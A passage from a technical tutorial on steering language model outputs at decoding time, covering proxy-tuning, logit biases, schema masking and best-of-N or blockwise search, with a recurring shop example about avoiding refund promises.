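The maths result shows the limits of a general chat pair. The pair did get the base model to work through problems. Given a word problem about selling eggs, Llama 2 13B gave only a number, which was wrong, while the proxy-tuned version wrote out the steps and got the right answer. Proxy-tuning raised the probability of the chosen token by an average of 0.131 on the left of an equals sign, where the model decides what to calculate, and by only 0.056 on the right, where it states the result. But deciding what to calculate takes mathematical skill, and the 7B models used for steering have less of it than a tuned 70B model.

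Fine-tuning the expert on the target task improves the steered model's results. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the 7B expert on about 7,500 maths problems, the steered 70B model scored 53.9%, compared with 40.6% for the expert alone and 67.9% for a 70B model tuned on the same problems. Steering closed 76% of the gap between the untuned and tuned 70B models. In more than 99% of its solutions, the steered model also marked the final answer in the same unusual way as the training data, so an expert can introduce a format that the base model would almost never produce unprompted.

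On code, the steered large model sometimes did worse than the small expert alone. Liu and colleagues used Code Llama 7B Python as the expert and measured how often at least one of ten attempts passed the tests. On CodexEval, the steered 13B model scored 65.7%, below the expert's 68.9%. The steered 70B model beat the expert on CodexEval with 70.7%, but scored 50.6% to the expert's 53.6% on DS-1000, a second set of programming problems.

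Rearranging the formula suggests why:

$$z = z_{\text{7B code}} + (z_{\text{13B base}} - z_{\text{7B base}})$$

Seen this way, the program starts with the small expert's logits and adds the difference between a larger general model's logits and a smaller one's. This helps when the larger model has more knowledge of the task, as with trivia, where the steered 70B model scored 62.7% and the small expert 55.8%. It helps less when extra training has already given the expert more knowledge of code than either general model has.

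Proxy-tuning therefore seems best at transferring ways of responding, such as following instructions, refusing, or showing working, while the large model supplies the knowledge. Avoiding promises is also a way of responding, so small guides have a reasonable chance of working for the shop.

### Transferring reasoning

In 2025, researchers began using the same formula to transfer long reasoning. In *RAST*, Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used small Qwen 2.5 models from before and after reinforcement learning on maths. They had first fed solutions from a reinforcement-trained 32B model through its base model, and found that the base model's top choice matched more than 95% of the tokens. Many of the differences came where the trained model started to check its work or try another approach. If training changes so few choices, a small pair might be able to supply those changes.

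Averaging the reported scores over six maths tests gives:

| Model | Average accuracy | Parameters run per token |
|---|---|---|
| 32B, untrained | 45.3% | 32 billion |
| 7B expert alone | 50.9% | 7 billion |
| 14B expert alone | 53.5% | 14 billion |
| 32B steered by the 7B pair | 53.7% | 46 billion |
| 32B steered by the 14B pair | 56.2% | 60 billion |
| 32B, trained directly | 58.8% | 32 billion |

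The steered models clearly improved on the untrained one. But the 32B model with a 7B pair did no better than the 14B expert alone, which needs less than a third of the computation. The case for steering is stronger when the program can make several attempts at each problem. In that setting, the model steered with the 14B pair solved at least as many problems as the directly trained 32B model on all six tests.

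Results on Llama 3.1 70B again suggest that small experts transfer the skills they were trained on. An 8B pair raised the 70B model's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, from 56.1% to 82.2%, but raised its scores on the other five tests by only 1 to 7 points. The 8B expert's training data included GSM8K problems.

A guide can also help when it is much smaller than the model it steers. *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (2025) used a 1.5B reasoning model to steer Qwen2.5-32B and raised its accuracy on four maths datasets by a relative 26%.

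### Setting the strength and the prompts

A strength of 1 is the natural starting point for a pair made by fine-tuning, because it applies the implicit reward unchanged. In proxy-tuning, answers to misleading questions kept getting more truthful as $\alpha$ rose from 0.2 to 2, but their informativeness peaked at 0.4. Liu and colleagues suggest that informativeness fell because stronger steering makes the model decline more questions. Ouyang and colleagues found that accuracy on one maths test held up for $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 1.5. *ProxyThinker* (2025), which applies the formula to models that read images, reports gains for $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 1, but performance fell towards that of the small expert as $\alpha$ approached 1.5.

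If the deployer trains the expert for one specific base model, training can also take the strength into account. *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* (2025) trains the small model with the large model's contribution added to its logits, and recommends giving that contribution the same weight in training and in use.

The three models don't need identical prompts. In proxy-tuning, the chat expert received each question in its chat format, while the other two models received it as plain text. Ouyang and colleagues attribute the smaller gains from their 1.5B pair partly to a prompt that didn't match the expert's training, so the expert's expected format is worth checking before changing $\alpha$.

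### Models with different vocabularies

The formula adds and subtracts logits entry by entry, so each entry must correspond to the same token in all three models. The models can come from different families, but they need the same vocabulary. *DLLG* (2026), a newer method that learns how to combine several expert models at each token, still assumes a shared vocabulary. According to *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026), three other methods, GaC, EVA and UNITE, map the models' distributions onto a shared vocabulary.

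Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, warn that combining mismatched vocabularies can bias the output. Their ByteSampler makes each model predict the next *byte*, so there is no need to map tokens. A byte is the unit in which computers store text, usually one letter in English. The 256 possible bytes are the same for every model.

ByteSampler finds the probability of each possible next byte by listing the token sequences that could produce the text so far, including those whose last token extends past the end of the text. It then groups these sequences by their next byte and adds up the probabilities in each group. After "The refund is" and a space, the shop's base model would give "g" 0.50, "d" 0.15 and "p" 0.35, where the 0.35 is the sum of 0.30 for "possible" and 0.05 for "pending". Once the program has chosen "p", the next byte is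 "o" with probability 0.30/0.35, or 0.86, and "e" with probability 0.14. The probability of "p" followed by "o" is therefore 0.35 times 0.86, or 0.30, which matches the original probability of "possible". For steering, the program computes these distributions for all three models and applies the logit formula to the bytes.

The list of sequences stays short because the tokenizer's rules exclude most ways of splitting a text. ByteSampler preserves the model's distribution except for any probability the model assigns to splits its tokenizer would never produce. It works with byte-pair encoding, the most common kind of tokenizer.

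Hayase and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B with OLMo 2 1B, using its instruction-tuned version as the expert and its base version as the anti-expert:

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 1B Instruct | Steered Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (following instructions) | 0.9% | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| GSM8K (maths) | 55.3% | 51.9% | 76.6% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 27.8% | 35.2% | 59.5% |

On maths and knowledge, the steered model beat both unsteered Llama and the small expert by more than 20 points. Llama's unsteered MMLU score is close to guessing, probably more because it had trouble with the question format than because it lacked knowledge, and the guides seem to have fixed the format problem. On AlpacaEval, the steered model only matched the small expert, so the larger model added nothing measurable. The experiment didn't include Llama's own instruction-tuned version, so it can't show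 how much of the benefit of direct tuning the method captured.

Steering byte by byte is slow. OLMo 2's tokens average about 4.5 characters of English, so a 300-token reply takes roughly 1,350 byte steps, and each step involves all three models. Steering by token is much faster if a guide with the right vocabulary exists.

### Alignment-aware decoding: using a model's own past

Alignment-aware decoding, by Berdoz and colleagues, compares a model's probabilities before and after preference tuning, so it needs no small guides. At each step, it picks the token with the highest ratio of tuned to untuned probability, among tokens at least a tenth as likely as the top token under the tuned model.

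Suppose the base probabilities in the refund example come from the shop's model before tuning, and those at $\alpha = 1$ come from the model after tuning. The cut-off of 0.07 rules out "guaranteed". "Possible" and "pending" then tie because tuning multiplied both probabilities by the same factor, even though "possible" is six times as likely as "pending" under the tuned model. Emulated fine-tuning would still rank "possible" higher because its formula includes the base model's probability.

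Alignment-aware decoding scored well with automatic judges. On one preference dataset, an 8B Llama model earned an average reward of 13.6 with greedy decoding, 15.6 with a version of emulated fine-tuning, and 19.3 with alignment-aware decoding. The choice of reference model matters, since contrastive decoding scored below greedy decoding when the amateur was an unrelated model (13.1 with a 1B model and 10.9 with a 3B model).

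Human raters preferred alignment-aware decoding to greedy decoding in 58.7% of comparisons for a 3B model, whereas the reward model scored it higher in 72%. The raters made 502 judgments across four rival methods. If these were divided evenly among the methods, 58.7% is about two standard errors above an even split. Raters preferred alignment-aware decoding to emulated fine-tuning more often, in 70.8% of comparisons.

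The method suits operators of models such as OLMo 2, whose developers publish the versions from before and after preference tuning. It is less dependable for models tuned with the reinforcement learning method PPO, for which Berdoz and colleagues report mixed results.

### What the extra models cost

For a 300-token reply, a pair of guides adds 600 small-model passes to the base model's 300. If computation is proportional to parameter count, two 7B guides increase it by 20% for a 70B base model and more than double it for a 13B one. Alignment-aware decoding always doubles computation because both of its models are full size.

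Liu and colleagues measured larger slowdowns, about 1.5 times at 70B and 2.4 times at 13B, mostly because they ran the three models one after another. When they ran them in parallel on three graphics cards, generation took about as long as with a single tuned model. Two 7B guides also need about 28 gigabytes of memory for their weights at two bytes per parameter, plus a separate cache of keys and values for each.

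*Speculative decoding* can recover much of the lost time. The small expert drafts several tokens, and the other two models check the draft in one pass each. The program keeps the tokens before the first one that differs from the token that steered decoding would produce. Mitchell and colleagues found that this sped up a steered Llama 2 70B on one dataset from 6.1 to 15.1 tokens per second without changing its output. The unsteered 70B model produced 9.3 tokens per second without speculative decoding, though it could use the same method.

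Most people with full-logit access run the base model themselves, so they could fine-tune it instead. Direct tuning scored higher on most of the tests above and doesn't require running extra models. A pair of small models is more attractive when the base model is too large to tune, or when the deployer wants to change the strength of the steering from one request to the next.

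## Working with partial probabilities, token biases and output schemas

A pair of small models can't steer a base model whose logits stay on the provider's server. Some commercial interfaces still allow weaker forms of steering by returning a few top logprobs, accepting fixed biases on chosen tokens or enforcing an output schema, though support varies by provider and model.

### Reweighting the tokens an API shows

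If an interface returns top logprobs and accepts prefill, a program can run FUDGE's loop using only the tokens whose logprobs are returned. At each step, the program sends the prompt and the reply so far, and requests one token with as many top logprobs as the interface allows. It multiplies each returned token's probability by the guide's score, rescales the products to sum to one, draws a token from them and adds it to the reply before the next request.

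Suppose the shop's interface shows only the top two tokens after "The refund is". The products are 0.05 for "guaranteed" and 0.24 for "possible", which normalize to steered probabilities of 0.17 and 0.83. With all four tokens visible, the probabilities were 0.11 and 0.55, and "denied" and "pending" shared the other 0.34. Now the model can't write either of those two, even though "pending" had the highest score from the guide.

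The program can bound this loss. The visible probabilities sum to 0.80, so the hidden tokens hold 0.20. Even if the guide gave every hidden token a perfect score, they would make up 0.20/(0.29 + 0.20), or 41%, of the target. The bound is loosest when the guide gives every visible token a low score, which is also when the hidden tokens matter most.

The caller can also request a token at temperature 1, accept it with probability equal to the guide's score, and request another after each rejection. This method can reach hidden tokens and samples exactly from the Bayes target without logprobs. In the example, 44% of draws are accepted, so each accepted token takes 2.3 requests on average.

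### Proxy-tuning GPT-3.5 with five logprobs

Liu and colleagues tried proxy-tuning on GPT-3.5 when the API returned only the top five logprobs. Every request started a new turn, so they couldn't continue a partly written answer and could steer only the first token. They therefore used multiple-choice questions, where the whole answer is one letter. The 3,531 questions came from RealtimeQA, a dataset built from news sites, and dated from June 2022 onwards, after the reported September 2021 cutoff of GPT-3.5's training data.

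The anti-expert was Llama 2 7B, and the expert was the same model after further training on news articles. For each question, the program added the difference between the expert's and anti-expert's scores to GPT-3.5's scores for A, B, C and D, then chose the letter with the highest result. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%, although the expert alone scored only 37.2%. The test took about 3,500 calls, one per question. Liu and colleagues excluded the 1.8% of questions for which none of the four letters appeared in GPT-3.5's top five tokens.

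The gain is about 80 questions. A deployer would probably see a smaller gain, because the researchers trained the expert on ten articles retrieved for each test question. An expert trained on general news would have less of the relevant information.

The API route still exists, but nobody can repeat the experiment on the same model. OpenAI's reference lists a shutdown date of September 13, 2024 for the version Liu and colleagues used, and October 23, 2026 for the general "gpt-3.5-turbo" name.

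### What a longer list still misses

Twenty logprobs are not much better than five for a guide that depends on particular words. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, measured whether a model under attack was heading towards refusal or compliance by comparing its logits for two word lists. They simulated a restricted API on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by deleting every logit outside the top k. Keeping the top 20 left only 2–3% of the refusal list, and the truncated measure agreed with the full one on the direction at 52% to 58% of steps, little better than chance. Keeping the top 200 left between 6.5% and 11% of the list.

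The refusal list had 51 tokens, so the top 20 could not have included all of them, and words like "sorry" are unlikely in the middle of most sentences. The simulation therefore suggests a serious problem for guides that add up the probabilities of a word list, as PPLM's topic guide does. The problem matters less for guides that only choose among likely continuations, since the top 20 tokens often hold most of the probability.

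### One call per token

The loop above needs one request per token instead of the usual one per reply. If the shop's prompt has 1,000 tokens and the reply has 300, the program sends about 345,000 input tokens instead of 1,000. At half a second per request, the customer waits two and a half minutes. Prompt caching can reduce the price of the repeated input, but the program still has to wait for 300 responses, one after another.

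If the program always takes the highest-scoring token, it can make far fewer requests. It requests the whole reply with logprobs at every position, and the guide checks the positions in order. At the first position where reweighting would change the token, the program substitutes the new token, discards the rest and requests a continuation. A reply with ten changes takes 11 requests, although the shop also pays for the discarded text.

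### Fixed biases

A token bias adds no requests, because the provider applies it at every step of an ordinary reply. The shop could set one up as follows:

1. Compare labelled replies to find words that are more common in promises, and look up the token numbers for each spelling, including versions with a capital letter or a leading space.
2. Start with a bias of about −1 or −2 on each token.
3. Generate replies to a set of tuning prompts, judge the finished text with a classifier and adjust the biases.
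4. Read some of the replies to see whether the model has switched to synonyms, such as "assured".

Large positive biases are risky. A bias of +10 multiplies a token's odds by about 22,000, so a token with a one-in-a-million chance at each step would turn up several times in a 300-token reply.

A fixed bias ignores context, which is its main weakness. A bias of −2.3 on "guaranteed" divides its odds by 10 and lowers its probability after "The refund is" from 0.50 to 0.09, close to the guide's target. If the reply instead begins "The refund is not", and the base model gives "guaranteed" a probability of 0.60, the word helps the shop. The same bias still cuts its probability to 0.13, so no single value is right for both prefixes.

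*Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (Cohen, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) works out when a fixed set of biases is enough. The ideal correction to a token's logit is the logarithm of the value function for the prefix followed by that token. A fixed set of biases matches these corrections exactly only if the differences between tokens' corrections are the same after every prefix. In the refund example, the correction for "guaranteed" is 2.08 lower than the correction for "possible" after "The refund is", but it should be about the same or higher after "The refund is not".

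They also give a way to estimate the best biases from samples. The base model writes answers, a checker gives each a reward $r$, and the program picks $M$ random positions from the answers. For each token $v$, it computes

$$\hat Z(v) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i:\,y_i = v}\frac{e^{r_i/\beta}}{p(v \mid \text{prefix}_i)}$$

where $y_i$ is the token at position $i$. Dividing by the token's probability compensates for how rarely the model tries unlikely tokens. The bias is the logarithm of $\hat Z(v)$ plus a small constant, which keeps tokens with little evidence from getting extreme values. The method needs no gradients, only the rewards and the logprob of each sampled token.

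On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the biases raised accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 30.3% to 33.1%. Accuracy on GPQA, a science test, rose from 22.2% to 28.9%, a gain of only three correct answers out of 45. A second set of biases, trained to shorten answers, cut the average MATH answer from 941 tokens to 864, while fine-tuning cut it to 466. The biases mostly favoured formatting and ways of ending an answer, which are useful in many contexts, and they couldn't supply missing reasoning.

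Cohen and colleagues ran the model on vLLM with a bias for every token in the vocabulary. A commercial API may not accept so many. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) reports that OpenAI's limit was 300 tokens. About 1,700 of the learned biases (1.3%) stood out in size, so a customer who sent only the largest 300 would probably lose part of an already small gain.

Limiting the bias to plausible words makes it somewhat more sensitive to context. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses word counts from labelled texts to build a table of how typical each token is of the wanted style. At each step, the method adds a constant to the logits of the most typical tokens among the base model's top candidates. GPT-4o placed 85% of the texts that Llama 3.1 8B generated this way at the intended reading level, compared with 37% with prompting.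 This comparison favours the method because the model had no instruction tuning, so prompting was bound to be weak. On a politeness test, accuracy rose from 57% to 77%, but perplexity also rose, from 18.6 to 25.9.

A fixed bias sent through an API can't adjust to the candidate list in this way. In *Logits are All We Need to Adapt Closed Models*, Hiranandani, Wu and colleagues (2025) train a model to reweight each token in context, which requires the provider to expose its logits.

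### Schemas and grammars as masks

When a customer supplies an output schema, the provider edits the logits on their behalf. At each step, software on the server works out which tokens could still lead to valid output, sets the logits of all other tokens to minus infinity and selects the next token from the rest. A grammar works the same way but can describe other formats, such as database queries.

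A schema controls form better than meaning. If the shop's schema has a free-text field called "reply", the output will be valid JSON, but the text inside can still promise a refund. It is safer to take the wording away from the model:

1. The shop defines a "decision" field that allows only "denied", "pending" and "ask a colleague".
2. It puts a free-text "reason" field before the decision, so that the model can work through the case first.
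3. Its own software discards the reason and turns the decision into a sentence that staff have written.

The allowed values include "Ask a colleague" because the mask forces the model to pick one even when it assigns all of them a low probability. The software also has to reject unfinished output. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) notes that a model under a mask can repeat itself endlessly, including under JSON schemas, and that smaller models do so more often. A reply that reaches the token limit while repeating is not valid JSON.

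### How a mask distorts the output

A mask allows any token that can still lead to a valid output, even if the model is unlikely to produce one from there. Suppose that without a mask, the model starts with opening A 90% of the time and opening B 10% of the time, and completes A validly in 1% of cases and B in 90%. Masking still picks A 90% of the time, because both openings are allowed. But valid outputs starting with A make up only 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 of what the unmasked model writes, while those starting with B make up 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The correct share for A is therefore 0.009/0.099, or about 9%.

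The size of the distortion depends on how much probability the mask removes along the way. If $m_t$ is the share of probability on allowed tokens at step $t$, a valid output $y$ has probability

$$P_{\text{mask}}(y) = \frac{P(y)}{m_1 m_2 \cdots m_T}$$

*AdapTrack* (2025) derives the equivalent formula for the ratio between two outputs. If the invalid endings of A and B all fail at the next token, the mask multiplies the probability of A's valid outputs by 100 and that of B's by only 1.11. The mask therefore favours the outputs that the model was least likely to finish correctly.

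In principle, the remedy is to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model would then complete the output validly. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) proves that this restores the correct distribution. The chance of valid completion is a value function, so in practice a program has to estimate it.

A deployer can check whether the problem is serious by describing the format in the prompt, turning the schema off and counting valid outputs. If 95% are valid, discarding the others and retrying is enough, which takes 1.05 requests per output on average and causes no distortion. In the A/B example, only 9.9% would be valid, so retrying would take about ten requests.

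Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, measured the effect on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Across six models, describing a JSON schema in the prompt lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 5.2 percentage points, and enforcing it with a mask lowered it by a further 9 to 28 points. Distortion may not explain the whole drop, because in the example they show, the schema has room only for the final answer, so the mask also stops the model from writing out its working.

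### Repairs for people who run the model

*Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method of the same name that goes back and changes earlier tokens after an error. When the text breaks a rule, the program subtracts the failed text's probability from the probability of each token that led to it. It then checks the tokens in order from the start, keeping each one with a probability equal to the ratio of its new probability to its old one (or always, if the ratio is above 1). It resumes generating at the first token it rejects.

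Suppose a single invalid ending makes up 99% of what follows A. After writing it, the program subtracts 0.891 from A's 0.9, leaving 0.009 for A and 0.1 for B. A's new probability is 0.08, so the program keeps A only 9% of the time and otherwise switches to B. About 9% of the final outputs begin with A, as they should. In general the method is approximate, because it corrects a prefix only after running into an error.

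Melcer and colleagues tested the method by having Mistral 7B write short texts without a given vowel. They compared it with ASAp, an older method that restarts from the beginning after every error.

| Method | Quality, out of 5 | Keeps to the spirit of the rule, out of 3 | Model calls per token of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 4.68 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Masking | 3.56 | 2.32 | 1 |
| ASAp | 1.72 | 2.36 | 321 |
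| Approximately aligned decoding | 4.52 | 2.84 | 4.2 |

Under masking, the model often began a word containing the banned letter and then had to misspell it, writing "brn" for "brain", for example. ASAp scored low on quality largely because it was limited to 2,000 model calls, which it often used up after a few words. The test used only 25 prompts.

The advantage of approximately aligned decoding shrinks when errors are rare. On a programming benchmark where undefined names were banned, a 15-billion-parameter model solved 31.6% of tasks with this method, 30.8% with masking and 30.6% without constraints.

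SHIM, a 2026 method, avoids backtracking by estimating the chance of a valid ending in advance. Özgü, Wu and colleagues, in *The Parser Already Knows*, sample 1,000 unconstrained outputs for each grammar and label them valid or invalid. They then train a small classifier to predict validity from the next token and the state of the software that checks the grammar. This is FUDGE's approach with a much simpler attribute. On 12 of 14 small grammars, a logistic regression classifier brought the output closer to the correct distribution than masking did. It took 2.5 seconds per output, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp. It was also better than masking on three of four database queries and worse on the other.

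Other repairs require more preparation. According to Özgü and colleagues, the method in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) first trains a simpler model to imitate the base model, then calculates the exact chance that the simpler model will reach a valid ending. *GrammarRL* (2026) trains the base model itself with the mask switched on, so it needs access to the weights.

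### Drafting first, then applying the schema

Customers of a commercial API can't change how the provider's mask works, but they can make the allowed tokens more likely before it applies. In *Draft-Conditioned Constrained Decoding*, Reddy and colleagues' method, the model first answers freely. A second request includes that draft in the prompt and enforces the schema. With the answer already written out, the model expects to produce the JSON version, so the mask has less to remove. (Sketch-guided decoding, a method for text access, also starts from a free draft.)

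The table shows accuracy on MATH500 for the six models. The first column of results has neither a schema nor a mask.

| Model | Free answer | Masked | Draft, then masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.6% | 6.0% | 19.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 45.6% | 15.0% | 38.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 54.2% | 33.4% | 46.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.4% | 43.6% | 52.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.2% | 28.6% | 35.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 76.0% | 47.6% | 58.6% |

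Drafting recovered between a third and three quarters of the lost accuracy, with the smallest share for the 7B and 14B Qwen models. On GSM8K's easier maths problems, the 1B model improved from 15.2% to 39.0% and the 14B model from 86.4% to 95.2%. The baseline wrote its answer in one pass, so part of the gain probably comes from reasoning first.

The second request mostly involves copying the draft into the required format, so a smaller and cheaper model can often handle it. That model can also copy the draft's mistakes. If the shop's draft promises a refund and the schema has a free-text field, the promise can reappear in that field and the JSON will still be valid. The shop should therefore run its classifier on the draft before sending the second request.

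## Steering with text access alone

When an interface returns only text, a program can reword the prompt, choose among the model's answers or rewrite them. Some ways of choosing and rewriting also require the interface to allow an unfinished answer to be continued.

| Procedure | What the interface must allow | What the deployer runs |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among whole answers | Several answers to one prompt | A scorer for finished text |
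| Choosing block by block | Continuing a partly written answer, usually through prefill | A prefix scorer |
| Rewriting | One answer | A language model that edits text |

### Best-of-N

1. The program sends the same prompt N times, with sampling on, and collects N complete answers.
2. The guide scores each answer.
3. The program returns the one with the highest score.

The requests can run in parallel, so the customer waits only for the slowest one, but the shop pays for all N. The method suits models with hidden reasoning because the model reasons separately for each answer. If it decides in some of those runs not to promise a refund, selection can pick one of the resulting answers.

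Best-of-N can only select from replies the base model generates. If 20% of those replies make no promise, 16 draws include at least one such reply with probability $1 - 0.8^{16}$, or 97%. If only 0.1% make no promise, the probability is 1.6%, and reaching 97% would take about 3,500 draws.

The drift from the base model has a simple formula. Let $u$ be the fraction of the base model's answers that score below a given answer. For a single draw, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N draws, its density is $N u^{N-1}$, because the other $N-1$ draws must all score lower. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density:

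$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \log\left(N u^{N-1}\right) du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The formula gives 1.84 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) at N = 16 and 4.55 at N = 256. Ties between answers reduce the true divergence, so the formula is an upper bound, and Mudgal and colleagues use it as one. For example, with a pass-or-fail guide and a 20% pass rate, the divergence can't exceed ln 5, or 1.61, however many answers the shop draws. The bound limits how far the output moves from the base model, but a small value doesn't mean the chosen answer is good.

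#### Flawed scores and repeated answers

A flawed guide does the most harm when good replies are rare. Suppose the shop's classifier passes 95% of replies that contain no promise and 5% of replies that contain one. If 20% of the base model's replies are good, meaning they contain no promise, then 17% of the replies that pass will contain one. If only 0.1% are good, that share rises to 98%. Drawing more replies doesn't change these percentages.

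Graded scores have a similar problem, because the highest of many scores is often an overestimate by the guide. *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* (Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis, 2025) describes a milder version called *soft best-of-N*, which picks answer $y$ with probability proportional to $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ instead of always taking the top one. With scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1 and $\beta = 0.2$, the four answers have probabilities of 50%, 30%, 18% and 1%. As N grows, the output approaches the reward target $p\,e^{r/\beta}$ instead of moving towards ever more extreme scores.

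Sampling can also fail because the answers to a prompt are nearly identical. The 97% figure assumes that every prompt has a 20% pass rate. If one customer message in five always gets a good reply and the others never do, the average is still 20%, but 16 draws succeed for only 20% of messages. The shop should measure the pass rate separately for each test message. Raising the temperature can add variety, but the newest Claude models don't support this. The shop can instead vary the prompt, for instance by asking for some replies to open with the returns process and others with a question.

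### Choosing block by block

Suppose a reply has ten blocks, and the base model has a 50% chance of writing each one without a promise. Only about one reply in a thousand then avoids promises throughout, so best-of-16 almost always fails. If the program instead draws four versions of each block and keeps a promise-free one before moving on, it succeeds with probability $(1 - 0.5^4)^{10}$, or 52%, while generating as much text as four full replies. This assumes that the scorer recognises promise-free blocks and that the blocks are independent.

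In blockwise controlled decoding, the program samples K continuations of M tokens, keeps the one with the highest prefix score, and repeats until the answer ends. It can show the user each block as soon as it is chosen. When Mudgal and colleagues used this method to lengthen replies, six candidates per block gave about the same length and KL bound as best-of-50. The method didn't match best-of-N for helpfulness and harmlessness, or for summaries.

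Noise in the scorer probably explains the difference. It affected even the length test, where the noisier scorer, trained by regression, chose blocks poorly although it had worked well for adjusting individual tokens. The block with the highest noisy score tends to be one that the scorer overrated, and the program repeats that mistake at every step.

Drift also accumulates, because the KL bound for a whole reply is the bound for one choice times the number of blocks. Choosing among six candidates for each 32-token block of a 300-token reply gives a bound of about 9.6 nats, compared with 0.96 for choosing once among six full replies. Mudgal and colleagues saw signs of overfitting begin at 10 nats and kept their comparisons below that. Blocks shorter than 32 tokens generally gave less improvement for the same drift. They didn't test longer blocks, because the efficiency gains over best-of-N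 would disappear.

#### Weak-to-strong search

A program can also keep several unfinished answers alive at once. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Search*, keep W of them, extend each with K sampled chunks of L tokens, and retain the W best of the resulting WK texts. For the score they use a small model before and after preference tuning:

$$s(y') = \log \pi_{\text{tuned}}(y') - \log \pi_{\text{untuned}}(y')$$

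This is the implicit reward from emulated fine-tuning, summed over the unfinished text $y'$. Because the small models score text instead of adjusting logits, they don't need the base model's scores and don't have to share its vocabulary. With W = 1 and chunks as long as the whole answer, the method becomes best-of-N.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 instructions, using 7B guides whose own answers beat GPT-4 Turbo's only about 10% of the time. It raised the win rate of Llama 3 70B Instruct from 34.4% to 37.9%, and that of GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, which they accessed through an API, from 16.0% to 20.1%. GPT-4 Turbo was both opponent and judge, so the gains may partly reflect the kinds of answers it rates highly. Still, best-of-N with the same guides gave little or no improvement over the stronger base models.

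The best way to divide 16 candidates depended on the task. Keeping one text and extending it 16 ways worked best for steering film reviews towards positive sentiment, while keeping eight texts and extending each two ways worked best for summarisation. Keeping several texts probably helps when an opening that scores well can still lead to a poor summary.

The GPT-3.5 experiments used chunks of 100 tokens because the API had to process the whole prefix again at each request. For a 1,000-token prompt, a 300-token reply and 16 candidates, each needing its own request, chunks of 100 tokens use about 53,000 input tokens in total, and chunks of five use 1.1 million. Best-of-16 uses 16,000.

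#### Spending more on the opening

*Adaptive Blockwise Search* keeps the total number of samples fixed but draws more of them early. With 12 samples for four blocks, it might draw 6, 3, 2 and 1 instead of 3 for each block. The paper's measurements support this schedule. The variance of reward scores among candidates fell by nearly 46% from the first block to the second, and by over 75% by the fourth, so there was less to gain from extra samples in later blocks.

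GPT-4.1 compared the steered answers with ordinary ones for eight models on four datasets. The front-loaded schedule had a higher win rate than best-of-30 at the same budget in 31 of the 32 cases. For Llama 3.1 8B on harmlessness prompts, the win rate was 78.0% with the schedule and 68.7% with best-of-30. For Mistral 7B on grade-school maths, it was 77.2% with the schedule and 53.7% with best-of-30. The exception was Pythia 6.9B on maths, with 19.1% for the schedule and 21.7% for best-of-30.

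The advantage is smaller on other measures. For DeepSeek 7B, the average reward on harmful questions was 0.23 with the schedule and 0.21 with best-of-N, and on maths both scored 0.31. The best schedules roughly halved the number of samples at each block, while steeper ones left too few for the later blocks. A front-loaded schedule works well when the first sentence determines whether a reply is good, but it would suit the shop's model poorly if that model tends to add promises in its closing line.

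#### BBox-Adapter: a small scorer for sentences

*BBox-Adapter* (Sun, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) uses sentences as blocks. The base model generates them, and a local model with 0.1 to 0.3 billion parameters selects among them in a search that keeps three partial answers. The local model is trained to rank reference answers, or answers that GPT-4 prefers, above the base model's other attempts. A cheaper version generates complete answers and scores each one once, which is best-of-N.

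The table shows results for GPT-3.5 Turbo on StrategyQA, whose questions require unstated reasoning steps, and on GSM8K. Costs are in dollars per thousand questions and exclude training.

| Method | StrategyQA accuracy | Cost | GSM8K accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 66.6% | 0.41 | 67.5% | 1.22 |
| Whole answers, scored once | 69.9% | 2.20 | 71.1% | 3.10 |
| Sentence by sentence | 71.6% | 5.37 | 74.3% | 12.46 |
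| Fine-tuning through Azure | 76.9% | 7.50 | 69.9% | 28.30 |

Choosing among whole answers achieved 65% of the sentence method's gain at 41% of its cost on StrategyQA, and 53% of the gain at 25% of the cost on GSM8K. A customer without prefill can therefore still get much of the benefit.

The scorer also worked on other base models without retraining, but only for some tasks. It raised Mixtral 8x7B's accuracy by 4.1 points on StrategyQA but only 0.15 points on GSM8K. Before training, the scorer made GPT-3.5 perform worse than it did without steering, so a deployer should compare a new scorer with random selection before using it.

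### Guided speculative inference needs more than text

In guided speculative inference, the method Geuter and colleagues introduce, a small local model drafts the steps of an answer and the base model writes only when the drafts are poor. For each step, the program does the following:

1. The small model writes N versions of the step.
2. A reward model scores each version, and the base model computes how likely it would have been to write that version.
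3. The program adjusts each reward to $r + \beta \log(p_{\text{base}}/p_{\text{small}})$ and draws one version by soft best-of-N.
4. If the adjusted reward is below a threshold, the program discards the drafts and applies soft best-of-N to N versions from the base model.

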